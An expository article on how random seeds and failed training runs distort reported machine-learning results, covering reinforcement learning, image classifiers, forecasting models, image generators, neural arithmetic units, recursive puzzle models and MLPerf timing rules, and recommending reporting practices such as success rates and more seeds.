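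The 75% threshold probably made matters worse. The average LSTM finished above 80% on the checks, close enough to the threshold that a few lucky or unlucky episodes could move a run across it. A threshold set in a wide gap between good and bad runs, like the gap between Oskin's converged and excluded models, would be more stable. Whether a run counts as a failure also depends on when training stops. In a second experiment with 300,000 steps instead of 200,000, all 20 LSTM runs acquired the task, so at least some of the earlier "failures" were probably slow learners. All these figures come from one small task and one algorithm, and other tasks will need different numbers.

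### How many seeds recent papers use

Agarwal and colleagues found in 2021 that three to ten runs per task were usual. Several recent papers on cheap environments use more:

| Paper | Seeds per method | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* | 9 (3 at first) | IQM |
| Singh | 10 | every run, mean and standard deviation |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | IQM and probability of improvement |
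| Dash | 20 | mean, standard deviation and range |
| *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* | 30 | median and interquartile range |
| *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* | 50 | mean with a bootstrap interval |
| Tanaka and Mahmood | 100 | 5th-to-95th percentile range |

Papers that discuss their seeds, like those cited here, are likely to use more of them, so they are not a representative sample. The spread between runs is still large. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained one method on a simple 8 × 8 grid and got success rates from 0.26 to 0.67, with a mean of 0.44. *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 30 seeds because different seeds can produce completely different learning curves. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning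 via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds, which also lets it estimate how likely a new run is to succeed. Even when all 50 runs succeed, the 95% interval for the success rate starts at 92.9%, so the failure rate could still be about 7%.

Papers that use many seeds for their main result may still use only one for other experiments. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained an agent for a two-player game from ten seeds and reported every win rate, from 55.7% to 93.9%, with a mean of 77.1%. Singh then removed parts of the method one at a time, using only seed 42. Without the reward for winning, the agent won 87.1% of its games. That is 10 percentage points above the full method's ten-seed mean, but 6.8 points below the full method's result from seed 42, the best of the ten. Removing the reward therefore appears to help in one comparison and hurt in the other, so the single run cannot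 show whether the reward is useful.

Repeating training runs is much more expensive when reinforcement learning is used to train language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, measured a standard deviation across seeds of about five percentage points. With that much variation, a researcher needs 16 seeds per method for an 80% chance of confirming a real five-point gain, and 99 for a two-point gain. The guide says that many published gains are about two points and that "almost nobody runs a hundred seeds."

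## Image and forecasting models trained a hundred times

Chance usually affects image classifiers and forecasting models less than it affects reinforcement learning agents. To measure the variation that remains, Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments of 100 runs each, changing only the seed. None of their image classifiers failed to learn, but some runs were outliers that an average over three seeds would usually not have included.

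### Which scores follow a bell curve

Coakley and Gundersen trained two types of image classifier, ResNets and Vision Transformers, on four collections of labelled pictures. ResNets pass a picture through many layers of small filters, while Vision Transformers compare patches of the picture with one another. Two of the collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each hold 60,000 tiny photographs, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively.

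The four forecasting models predict road traffic, the weather or the temperature of power-grid equipment, between 96 and 720 time steps ahead. They range from NLinear, which is little more than a weighted sum of past values, to Autoformer, which has over ten million weights. Their score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between prediction and truth, so lower is better. The GPU used only operations that give the same result every time, which removed hardware randomness.

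The main analysis covers 122 combinations of model and task, 28 for images and 94 for forecasting. Coakley and Gundersen applied the Shapiro–Wilk test to each combination's scores to check whether they could plausibly come from a bell curve. At the 5% level, 71 of the 122 sets of scores failed, whereas about six would fail by chance if every set followed a bell curve. Of the 71 sets, 59 came from forecasting, as did 37 of the 39 that departed strongly from the curve.

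The paper finds no significant tendency for image classifiers' results to depart from a normal distribution, but it tests only whether more than half of the sets of runs do so. Twelve of the 28 image-classifier sets failed the normality test, compared with the one or two expected by chance, although most departed only mildly.

### Outliers that are not failures

Coakley and Gundersen counted unusually bad runs with the quartile rule described earlier (1.5 times the distance between the quartiles). A run counts as a bad outlier if its accuracy is below the lower limit or its forecasting error is above the upper limit. If scores followed a bell curve, roughly half a run in every hundred would fall beyond each limit. The forecasting models had 266 bad outliers in 94 sets, or 2.8 per hundred runs. The image classifiers that started from random weights had 22 in 22 sets, or 1.0 per hundred. Unusually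 good forecasting runs were no more common than a bell curve predicts (34 in 94 sets), so the forecasting scores have a long tail only on the bad side.

Coakley and Gundersen conclude that image classifiers are more robust. They suggest that researchers have put more work into stabilising them, and cite 12,704 papers on such techniques for images against 710 for forecasting. But the totals for each model, added up from the paper's appendix, show that the gap comes mostly from two models:

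| Models | Sets of 100 runs | Bad outliers | Per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLinear | 24 | 135 | 5.6 |
| Autoformer | 24 | 72 | 3.0 |
| TSMixer | 24 | 34 | 1.4 |
| iTransformer | 22 | 25 | 1.1 |
| Image classifiers, random initial weights | 22 | 22 | 1.0 |

TSMixer and iTransformer have about the same rate as the image classifiers, so the difference seems to come from particular models more than from forecasting in general.

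An outlier can also be a good run. On one task, NLinear had 14 bad outliers, the most of any set. Its 100 errors averaged 0.451, and the best and worst were only 0.0023 apart. Autoformer had one bad outlier on the same task, but its errors averaged 0.503 and covered a range 25 times as wide. Even NLinear's worst run had a much lower error than Autoformer's average. The outlier rule measures distance relative to the method's own quartile range, so when a method's scores are very consistent, even a small deviation can count as an outlier.

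None of the 2,800 image classification runs came close to failing. The lowest score was above 46%, on a task where guessing scores 1%. The spread in scores still differed between similar networks. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 0.22 points for ResNet20, 0.61 for ResNet56 and 0.17 for ResNet110 (the numbers in the names are layer counts). Only the ResNet110 recipe included a learning-rate warm-up, which the researchers added because that network has trouble converging at first. ResNet56 may be deep enough to need one too, but the study did not test this.

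### Longer training can narrow the spread or widen it

For six models, Coakley and Gundersen recorded the scores of 100 runs at several training lengths. Three of them show how differently models behave:

| Model | Training | Mean score | Range, best to worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 10 epochs | 75.9% | 11.0 points |
| ResNet20 | 50 epochs | 88.2% | 2.2 points |
| ResNet20 | 200 epochs | 91.2% | 1.2 points |
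| Autoformer | 1 epoch | 0.459 | 0.088 |
| Autoformer | 10 epochs | 0.511 | 0.269 |
| NLinear | 1 epoch | 0.407 | 0.019 |
| NLinear | 10 epochs | 0.392 | 0.0008 |

ResNet20's range shrank to about a ninth of its early value, despite a small rise between 100 and 125 epochs. A researcher who compares image classifiers after ten epochs to save money therefore needs more seeds. With more training, Autoformer's error rose and its range tripled.

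A common remedy for models like Autoformer is early stopping, which ends a run once its score on held-out data stops improving. Coakley and Gundersen judge that it balances performance and robustness well. On the task in the table, it helped Autoformer, whose range was 0.064 with early stopping in the main experiment, but it seems to have hurt NLinear. With early stopping, NLinear's errors had a range of 0.027 and five bad outliers, while training for ten full epochs gave a range about 34 times smaller and a slightly lower average error. Some NLinear runs probably stopped too soon. If the same thing happened on other tasks, many of the 135 outliers came from the stopping rule rather than the model, much as most failed BERT runs came from the optimizer.

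### What a three-seed average would have missed

The forecasting models averaged 2.8 bad outliers per hundred runs. At that rate, an experiment with three runs has about a 92% chance of containing none, and one with ten runs has about a 75% chance. It takes about 105 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The most extreme case is NLinear predicting equipment temperature 336 hours ahead. Its mean error over 100 runs was 0.4277, ahead of TSMixer at 0.4299 and iTransformer at 0.4328. The published standard deviation, range and skewness (a measure of how lopsided the scores are) together imply that a single run, with an error of about 0.486, accounts for about nine-tenths of the variance. Groups that trained NLinear three times would have reported very different things:

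| Runs | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.4277 | 0.0062 |
| Three, without the worst run (97% of experiments) | about 0.427 | about 0.002 |
| Three, with the worst run (3% of experiments) | about 0.447 | about 0.034 |

Nearly every group would have ranked NLinear first with a small error bar, but an unlucky few would have ranked it third. The mean over 100 runs hides the bad run almost as well, because that run shifts the mean by only 0.0006. Whether this matters depends on the use. The bad run was slightly worse than an average Autoformer run, so it forecast poorly but still worked.

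Three seeds are also too few to resolve ordinary differences. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared three versions of an image-recognition method with three seeds each and found average accuracies between 85.13% and 85.27%. One version led another by 0.10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to +0.82. The interval is wide partly because, with three paired differences, it extends 4.3 standard errors either side instead of the 1.96 used for large samples. The paper states that the result does not show the versions are equivalent.

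### Sixteen runs of a digit recogniser

Older image classifiers did sometimes fail. In 2020, Pham, Qian and colleagues, in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained six networks 16 times each with 11 combinations of software libraries. They reported the largest gap between the best and worst of 16 identical runs. For LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, the best run scored 99.0% and the worst 8.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Four of the 16 runs scored under 20% (8.6%, 9.9%, 10.6% and 19.7%).

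If the other 12 runs averaged about 98.8%, the formula for two groups of runs gives a standard deviation of 38.7, matching the published figure. The mean of all 16 runs would then be about 77%, far from the score of any single run. Three runs drawn at random from these 16 would include no failure 39% of the time. These runs used the worst of the 11 library combinations for LeNet5, so their 25% failure rate probably overstates how often the network usually fails.

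The paper's abstract reports a much smaller difference between identical runs, up to 10.8 points "even after excluding weak models". That exclusion removed all LeNet5 runs, not only the four that failed. The 10.8 points come from LeNet1, a smaller network whose runs scored between 87.8% and 98.6%.

That gap probably comes from a partial failure. In one LeNet1 run, the network could not recognise one of the ten digits, which by itself costs about ten points of accuracy. The standard deviation fits this too. If 15 runs score the same and one scores 10.8 points lower, the standard deviation is 10.8/√16 = 2.7, and the published one is 2.6. LeNet4 shows the same pattern. The headline therefore depends on how much failure the exclusion rule tolerates:

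| Networks counted | Largest gap between identical runs | Network |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 90.4 points | LeNet5 |
| Without the network that had runs below 20% | 10.8 points | LeNet1 |
| Also without networks where a run missed a whole digit | 2.8 points | WRN-28-10 |

Pham and colleagues disclose the exclusion in the abstract and the 90.4-point gap in the introduction. But readers could misinterpret the 10.8-point figure, which is several times the ordinary variation between working models and about an eighth of the worst case.

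When they fixed the seed, LeNet5's largest gap fell to 1.2 points, and they attribute the failures to the random initial weights. Fixing a seed does not make the recipe reliable, because it only repeats one random draw, and theirs happened to work. They also surveyed 225 conference papers that trained neural networks, and only about 19.5% used several identical runs to measure the variation.

### Lucky seeds without failures

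In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) looked for seeds that gave unusually high or low accuracy when training a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. Over 500 seeds, accuracy ranged from 90.14% to 91.41%, with a mean of 90.70% and a standard deviation of 0.20. Picard also trained a shorter version with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run, and accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%.

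Picard calls the extreme seeds "black swans" and notes that computer vision researchers would treat a gap of nearly two points as a publishable advance. But larger samples tend to have wider ranges. For a bell curve with these standard deviations, the expected range is about 1.2 points for 500 runs and 1.8 for 10,000, and the observed ranges were 1.27 and 1.82. The 10,500 runs therefore include as many lucky and unlucky seeds as expected, and no failed runs.

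Researchers may search for lucky seeds without meaning to. Each time they adjust a model and retrain it, they draw new random numbers, and they keep the changes that seem to help. Picard adds that the main vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year and that reviewers favour high scores. The argument is plausible, but it does not measure how many published results are inflated. Picard recommends reporting the minimum and maximum as well as the mean and standard deviation.

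A lucky seed may not give a better model. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Jordan, in which seeds that did better on one set of test data did no better on another (the correlation was only 3.1%). Certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that small changes cannot alter the model's answer, can also vary much more across seeds than accuracy does. The 2026 paper measured a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points across ten seeds, compared with about 0.1 for the accuracy of Picard's larger ImageNet models.

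### Rankings that change with the seed

Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, trained a set of well-known image classifiers from ten seeds on each of six datasets. They then repeatedly drew one run per network and ranked the networks by those runs. The order changed greatly from draw to draw on MNIST, the digit dataset, but was much steadier on the harder CIFAR-100. Good networks score closer together on easy datasets, so the same small variation across seeds affects their ranking more.

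*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) studied five tasks with 200 runs for each source of randomness. The choice of training and test examples caused the most variation, and the initial weights usually caused less than half as much. Total variation was about as large as the typical gain that papers on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 reported over earlier work.

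They also simulated how often different rules reach the wrong verdict about whether method A beats method B. They count A as meaningfully better if a run of A beats a run of B at least 75% of the time:

| Rule | False alarms | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run each | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs each, with a fixed minimum gap | under 5% | about 90% |
| Test of how often A beats B | about 5% | about 30% |

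Averaging 50 runs misses more improvements than using a single run because of the minimum gap, which was set at about two standard deviations to match typical published gains. When scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a model needs a gap of only about one standard deviation to win 75% of the time. Averaging 50 runs measures the gap precisely, so the rule reliably rejects improvements between one and two standard deviations.

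The recommended test uses the share of paired runs that method A wins. It treats the result as convincing if the confidence interval for that share lies above 50% and extends past 75%. The test accounts for variation, but it ignores how much a method loses by. Over many runs, method B from the earlier example beats A in 80% of pairs, so the test would favour B, although B's all-run mean is 2.8 points lower. A method that always wins when it converges can fail to converge in up to a quarter of runs and still meet the 75% mark.

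### An image generator with two kinds of seed

Image generators involve chance after training as well as during it, whereas a trained classifier gives the same answer every time it sees the same picture. *The FID Lottery* studied SiT, a generator that learns to turn random noise into a picture step by step. The training seed fixes the initial weights, the order of the examples and the noise added to the pictures during training, so changing it gives a different model. The sampling seed fixes the random noise from which the finished model makes its pictures, so changing it gives new pictures from the same model.

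The usual score for such models is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). Researchers generate 50,000 pictures and pass them, along with 50,000 real ones, through a network called Inception, which turns each picture into a long list of numbers. They summarise each collection by the mean μ of these lists and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how the numbers vary together. With R for real and G for generated pictures,

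FID = ‖μ_R − μ_G‖² + tr(Σ_R + Σ_G − 2(Σ_R Σ_G)^{1/2}),

where tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Two collections with the same mean and covariance have an FID of 0, so lower is better. The score describes the whole collection, so no single picture has one.

Twenty-five models trained with different seeds, each sampled with ten seeds, gave 250 scores between 33.59 and 35.69. The standard deviation was 0.14 between collections from the same model and 0.44 between the averages of different models. Many papers generate several collections from one model and use their spread as the error bar, which leaves out the larger variation between training runs. Generating more collections shrinks the error bar without accounting for that variation.

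Ranking the models by their average, best or worst score gives different orders, and the seed with the best average does not have the best single score. The averages of the 25 models differ by about 0.07 from one rank to the next. An average of ten scores has a standard error of 0.04, while the best (lowest) of ten varies by about 0.08. Ranking by the best score is therefore about twice as noisy, and neighbouring models easily swap places. Reporting the best of ten collections lowers a model's FID by about 0.2 compared with its average.

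Choosing a good training seed in advance doesn't work well either. The paper combined ten sets of initial weights with 15 combinations of data order and training noise. The set with the best overall average came first in only five of the 15 combinations. Checking runs partway through training helps less than it did for BERT, where a researcher could spot bad runs early. After 200,000 of 2 million steps, the seeds' ranking had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.61 with their final ranking.

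Differences between seeds can look like real advances. For the largest model, the luckiest seed reached the same score after 1 million steps that the unluckiest reached after 2 million. The spread stayed at 1–2% of the average FID for nearly every model size and training length, so the paper advises treating differences below about 2% as inconclusive. These figures come from one family of models on one dataset, and other generators may vary more or less.

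In the study's test of ten learning rates, three of the smallest model's ten runs diverged at the highest rate, with FIDs above 300, and the averages excluded them. That rate had the best average ordinary FID for every model size. The three diverged runs alone would have contributed at least 90 points to the smallest model's average, so including them would almost certainly have moved that rate out of first place for that model. The paper warns that reporting such an average without the number of diverged runs is misleading.

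## Algorithmic puzzles that a network learns fully or not at all

A network that has learned the exact rule for multiplication gets the right answer for numbers of any size, while one that has only approximated the rule on its training numbers gives wrong answers on other numbers. Runs on tasks like this often fall into these two groups, and their mean result lies between them, where there may be no runs.

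Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, trained eight versions of a small model to fill in the missing operators in an expression when given its value. The versions differed only in how training passed gradients back through the model's repeated steps. All eight got at least 89% right when the value was in the training range, 0 to 101. For values from 102 to 201, four versions scored between 8% and 24% and the other four between 47% and 71%. Two versions with neighbouring settings scored 8.8% and 65.5%. Each version was trained only once, and all used the same seed, so the gap could come from the setting or from chance.

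Small differences in per-cell accuracy can produce large differences in puzzle scores because researchers usually report exact accuracy, which counts a puzzle as solved only if every cell is right. If a network fills each of a Sudoku's 81 cells correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it solves 0.99⁸¹ ≈ 44% of the puzzles. At 95% per cell it solves under 2%, and at 99.9% it solves 92%. In another of Shakhvalieva and colleagues' experiments, a model got 87.5% of the cells right on a maze task but solved no mazes.

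### From mean error to success rate

Trask and colleagues introduced the NALU, a network layer for exact arithmetic, in *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018). One part of the layer adds and subtracts, another multiplies and divides, and a learned gate chooses between them. They judged it mainly by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the network's answer and the true one. On one set of tasks the NALU's errors range from under 0.000001 to 0.003492, but it is hard to tell from these numbers whether the network has learned the rule.

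In *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*, Madsen and Johansen (2019) argued that a solution to a logical problem is either correct or wrong, so the size of the error is not very informative. Researchers were also comparing single networks, which hides how much the result depends on the initial weights. Averaging over seeds does not solve this, because failed runs distort the mean. If 99 runs have almost no error and one has an error of 1,000, the mean error is about 10, which is not close to the error of any run.

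In their test, the network receives 100 numbers, adds up two overlapping groups of 25, and then adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides the two sums. It must learn from examples which numbers belong to each group. The numbers are between 1 and 2 in training and between 2 and 6 in testing. A run succeeds if its test error is smaller than that of a nearly perfect solution whose weights are each off by 0.00001. That allows an error of about 0.002 in a sum of about 100.

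They then report the share of seeds that succeed, with a 95% Wilson interval. If a share p̂ of n runs succeeds and z = 1.96, the interval is

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

For 31 successes in 100 runs, this gives 23% to 41%. The third measure is the number of training steps before a run first succeeds, averaged over successful runs only.

In Madsen and Johansen (2020), in *Neural Arithmetic Units*, the same measures show how much two new designs helped, the NAU for addition and the NMU for multiplication. Each row covers 100 seeds:

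| Task | Network | Success rate | 95% interval | Mean steps to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply | NALU | 0% | 0–4% | none |
| Multiply | NALU's two parts in the right order, no gate | 31% | 23–41% | 3.0 million |
| Multiply | NMU | 98% | 93–99% | 1.5 million |
| Subtract | NALU | 14% | 9–22% | 1.9 million |
| Subtract | Ordinary linear network | 7% | 3–14% | 1.4 million |
| Subtract | NAU | 100% | 96–100% | 0.16 million |

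Time to success can be misleading when reported without the success rate. On subtraction, the linear network looks faster than the NALU but succeeds half as often. On multiplication, the NMU looks only twice as fast as the version without a gate. But if a researcher stopped each failed run after the full 5 million steps and started again until one succeeded, the NMU would need about 1.6 million steps on average and the version without a gate about 14 million, about nine times as many.

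Madsen and Johansen traced many of the failures to the gate. Both parts of the NALU began to learn, and then the gate converged to one of them almost at random. If it was the wrong part, the right one received no gradient and could not recover. The multiplying part can also be unstable because it raises each input to the power of its weight, so a slightly negative weight and an input near zero make the output explode. The NMU, which cannot divide, instead multiplies terms of the form wx + 1 − w, where x is an input and w its weight. A weight of 1 includes the input, and a weight of 0 leaves it out by multiplying by 1.

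The success rate depends on the task's details as well as on the network. *A Primer for Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (2021) uses the same method with 25 seeds per setting. The NALU's adding part learned to add in 84% of runs when the training numbers were between −20 and −10, and in none when they were between −0.2 and −0.1. With only 25 seeds, the confidence interval for the 84% success rate is 65% to 94%.

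A network can meet a strict success criterion and still have learned the wrong rule. When Madsen and Johansen joined a multiplication unit to a network that reads handwritten digits, the digit network could learn to output 81 for a 9 while the multiplication unit gave it a weight of 0.1, which still produces the right value because 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 = 9. They added a penalty to training to prevent this.

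In the reinforcement learning example, many runs finished near the threshold, so comparisons needed many more runs when scores were converted to passes and failures. The increase should be smaller for exact arithmetic, where a network that has learned the right rule has almost no error and one that hasn't usually has a large error.

### Adding stabilising steps one at a time

Recent work on puzzles uses small recursive models, which apply the same few layers to their own internal state many times before answering. In *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026), an ordinary network scored 2.6% on very hard Sudokus, while a recursive one with about a twentieth as many weights scored 84.8%.

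These models can be unstable, and Shakhvalieva and colleagues tested remedies on Sudoku and the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that changes by a fixed rule, and the model must give the exact grid after a stated number of steps. They added four remedies cumulatively. The gate here is a learned factor that controls how much of each update the model applies to its state. Gradient clipping limits the size of the gradients. Dropout switches off the same parts of the network at every repetition, and the last step adds a little random noise to the internal state. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds:

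| Configuration | Game of Life | Game of Life, new patterns and longer horizons | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 61.95 ± 3.32 | 63.87 ± 2.90 | 97.29 ± 1.06 |
| + gate | 64.24 ± 2.59 | 65.89 ± 2.77 | 98.41 ± 0.25 |
| + gradient clipping | 62.41 ± 1.56 | 63.87 ± 1.54 | 98.50 ± 0.20 |
| + dropout | 61.82 ± 0.34 | 62.09 ± 0.41 | 98.36 ± 0.25 |
| + noise (final) | 66.08 ± 0.11 | 65.80 ± 0.13 | 98.41 ± 0.21 |

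From the base to the final version, the first column rises by 4.1 points. Shakhvalieva and colleagues do not give the individual scores, so nobody can tell from the table how much of this came from fewer bad runs. But three scores with a known mean and standard deviation can only take certain patterns. If the standard deviation divides by n − 1, these are three possibilities for the base version:

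| Pattern | Base scores | Gain from fewer bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| One bad run | 63.9, 63.9, 58.1 | 1.9 of 4.1 points |
| Two bad runs | 65.8, 60.0, 60.0 | 3.8 of 4.1 points |
| Evenly spread | 65.3, 62.0, 58.6 | no distinct bad runs |

Fewer bad runs could therefore account for anywhere from none to more than nine-tenths of the gain. The same is true of the first step on Sudoku, where adding the gate raised the mean by 1.1 points. One good base run at 98.5 and two bad ones at 96.7 would fit the published figures, in which case the gate would have improved only the bad runs.

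With three runs, no score can be more than 1.15 standard deviations from the mean, so every base run on the Game of Life scored at least 58, and none failed outright as most of the NALU runs did. The study gives 7.1% for an earlier recursive model, TRM, on the same task, but doesn't say how many seeds that figure is based on. The last step, adding noise, must also have produced better runs, because every dropout run scored at most 62.2 and every final run at least 65.9.

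The evidence for the narrower spread is stronger than the evidence for the higher mean. If scores follow a bell curve, two versions with the same true spread would give standard deviations as different as 3.32 and 0.11 in only about 0.2% of experiments. Two versions with the same true mean would show a gap of at least 4.1 points in about 16% of experiments.

However, the final standard deviation of 0.11 probably describes each run's peak accuracy. One of the final Game of Life seeds that the study follows peaked at 65.98% a little over halfway through training and ended at 64.01%. Three runs with a mean of 66.08 and a standard deviation of 0.11 could include a score of 65.98 but not 64.01. The table therefore gives little information about how much the finished models differ.

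### When some runs collapse late

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, show how much the choice of moment can matter. They compared TRM with their own simplified version, STRM, and printed both seeds separately, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training:

| Task | Model | Best checkpoint, seeds 0 and 1 | End of training, seeds 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | TRM | 88.4, 88.1 | 70.0, 84.6 |
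| Sudoku | STRM | 91.3, 93.0 | 90.3, 92.1 |
| Maze | TRM | 94.0, 95.0 | 72.1, 93.8 |
| Maze | STRM | 95.1, 93.3 | 94.3, 92.2 |

On Sudoku, TRM's accuracy on new puzzles fell late in training while its accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising. STRM leads TRM by 13.9 points at the end of training but by only 3.8 when both are compared at their best checkpoints, so about ten points of the final lead come from avoiding the late decline.

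On mazes, STRM leads by 10.3 points at the end of training but trails by 0.3 at the best checkpoints. The collapse of one TRM run accounts for the whole lead, and the other TRM run beat one of the two STRM runs. A table with only "83.0 ± 15.3" for TRM would have hidden this. The best-checkpoint scores are slightly too high for both models because Glass and colleagues chose the checkpoints using test puzzles. Users could avoid most of the collapse by using a separate set of puzzles to decide when to stop training.

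### When the mean serves well

Runs on a puzzle with an exact rule do not always split into those that learn it fully and those that fail. Each Sudoku is either solved or not, but a run's score is the share it solves out of hundreds of thousands, and a network can learn a method that works on most of them. If all seeds learn about equally good methods, their scores will be close together.

Huang and colleagues found this when they trained a TRM-style baseline and their own version with five random seeds each. Their version starts from a random internal state and adds noise at each step.

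| | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.33 | 0.59 | 83.59–85.07 |
| Equilibrium Reasoner | 86.18 | 0.44 | 85.63–86.72 |

The intervals extend 2.78 standard errors each way, which is correct for five runs. The gap of 1.85 points is more than five times its standard error. With five runs, no score can be more than 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, so the best possible baseline run and the worst possible run of the new version would both score 85.39. Every run of the new version therefore almost certainly beat every baseline run. None of the runs can have failed, and the mean is a good estimate of what one training run will give.

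The standard deviation also helps to judge the study's other results, many of which come from single runs. Huang and colleagues tried nine settings for the size of the random starting state and got accuracies from 86.03% to 87.30%. If each setting has a standard deviation of 0.44 points, nine runs of a single setting would typically span about 1.3 points, so the sweep gives no good reason to prefer one setting.

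### A test for two clusters

A reader who has only a mean and a standard deviation can check whether they could hide two groups. Let L be the score of a run that learned nothing and U the best score a working run could get. The standard deviation is largest when every run scores either L or U. By the formula for two groups of runs, that maximum is

√( (U − m)(m − L) ),

where m is the published mean. If the scores were spread evenly between L and U, the standard deviation would be about 58% of the maximum. A published figure above about 60% therefore suggests that the runs bunch at the two ends.

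Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, trained small recursive models on chess, Sudoku and a running-sum task, and some of the accuracies have very large standard deviations. The test separates them clearly from the results above:

| Result | Mean ± standard deviation | L and U | Largest possible | Share of largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, new version | 86.18 ± 0.44 | 0, 100 | 34.5 | 1% |
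| Shakhvalieva and colleagues, base, Game of Life | 61.95 ± 3.32 | 0, 100 | 48.6 | 7% |
| BERT on CoLA, original recipe | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 0, 64.6 | 29.4 | 87% |
| Labovich | 84.9 ± 32.3 | 0, 100 | 35.8 | 90% |
| Labovich | 55.5 ± 48.0 | 0, 100 | 49.7 | 97% |
| Labovich | 29.1 ± 46.8 | 0, 100 | 45.4 | 103% |

The last share is above 100% because dividing by n − 1 raises the standard deviation when there are few runs. Correcting for this multiplies the maximum by √(n/(n − 1)), which is 1.22 for three runs. When the test suggests two groups, (U − m)/(U − L) gives a rough failure rate. For 55.5 ± 48.0 this rate is about 45%, and runs typically either succeeded almost perfectly or failed almost completely.

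The best published run is a better choice for U than 100, a score that no BERT run came near on CoLA and that would make BERT's share only 51%. The test also misses a run that is only somewhat worse than the rest, such as the collapsed TRM run on mazes. The spread there (83.0 ± 15.3) is 41% of the largest possible, before the correction for having only two runs. The test also misses recipes that nearly always fail, as BERT's original recipe did on RTE, so readers should compare the mean with L before looking at the spread.

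## Benchmarks that time training to a target score

Some benchmarks fix a target score and measure how long training takes to reach it. A run that learns nothing never reaches the target, so it has no training time, whereas in most of the earlier examples it still had a score, usually close to chance. The organisers must assign it a time, leave it out or reject the whole set of runs.

### Choosing a time limit

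*Benchmarking Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Hamey, 1991) reviewed how researchers timed the training of small networks. They usually trained 25 or 100 times, stopped every run after a fixed number of epochs T, and recorded T as the time of each run that had not succeeded. Many then reported the mean time of the successful runs and the success rate, both of which depend on T. Hamey trained networks 1,000 times with each of two algorithms on exclusive-or, a task in which the network must output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An algorithm called descending epsilon succeeded more often than ordinary back-propagation when the limit was 10,000 epochs, but less often when it was 3,000.

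In a larger experiment on the same task, with 10,000 runs and a limit of 2,000 epochs, 76% of runs succeeded, in 50 epochs on average. That looks fast, but each failed run used 2,000 epochs and produced nothing. A method from 1988 by Scott Fahlman counts this cost by assuming that the researcher restarts after every failure. If N runs take times t₁ to t_N, with T for each failed run, and S of them succeed, then

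restart average = (t₁ + … + t_N) / S.

For exclusive-or this gives (0.76 × 50 + 0.24 × 2,000) / 0.76, or about 680 epochs per trained network. Hamey found that stopping every run at 49 epochs reduces this to 59 epochs, because most runs that succeed do so early. The paper proposes reporting this minimum, which doesn't depend on the choice of T. On a second task, where every run succeeded, the mean over successful runs and the restart average were both 124 epochs. However, finding the best limit for exclusive-or took thousands of runs, which is impractical for a large model.

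### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, compares computer systems by how long they take to train neural networks to a target score. In its Closed division, every competitor trains the same networks by the same method, for instance an image classifier to 75.9% accuracy. Training times vary even on one machine, so each result needs several runs. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, explain that submitters drop the fastest and slowest times and average the rest. The benchmark uses five runs for vision tasks, which put 90% of results from the same system within 5% of one another, and ten for other tasks, which put 90% within 10%.

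By the 2023 round, the minimum number of runs differed more widely between benchmarks. Dell's *MLPerf Training introduction* lists a minimum of 40 runs for medical image segmentation (outlining structures in scans) and three for the large language model. Dell attributes such differences to how much training times vary, what a run costs and how likely it is to converge. With three runs, dropping the fastest and slowest leaves only the middle one.

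Under the training rules for that round, a run that never reached the target counted as the slowest run, so the average excluded it. A result with more than one such run was invalid. For medical segmentation, submitters dropped the four fastest and four slowest of the 40 runs, and up to four runs could fail to reach the target.

Suppose four runs take 10, 10, 11 and 12 minutes and a fifth never converges. Dropping the fastest run and the failed run, which counts as the slowest, leaves 10, 11 and 12, so the average is 11 minutes. It would also be 11 minutes if the fifth run had converged in 13 minutes or 13 hours. If two runs fail, only one of them is dropped, so the average is not finite.

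The chance of a valid result depends on both the failure rate and the number of runs:

| Runs | Failures allowed | Valid at a 5% failure rate | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 5 | 1 | 98% | 92% | 74% |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 74% | 38% |
| 40 | 4 | 95% | 63% | 8% |

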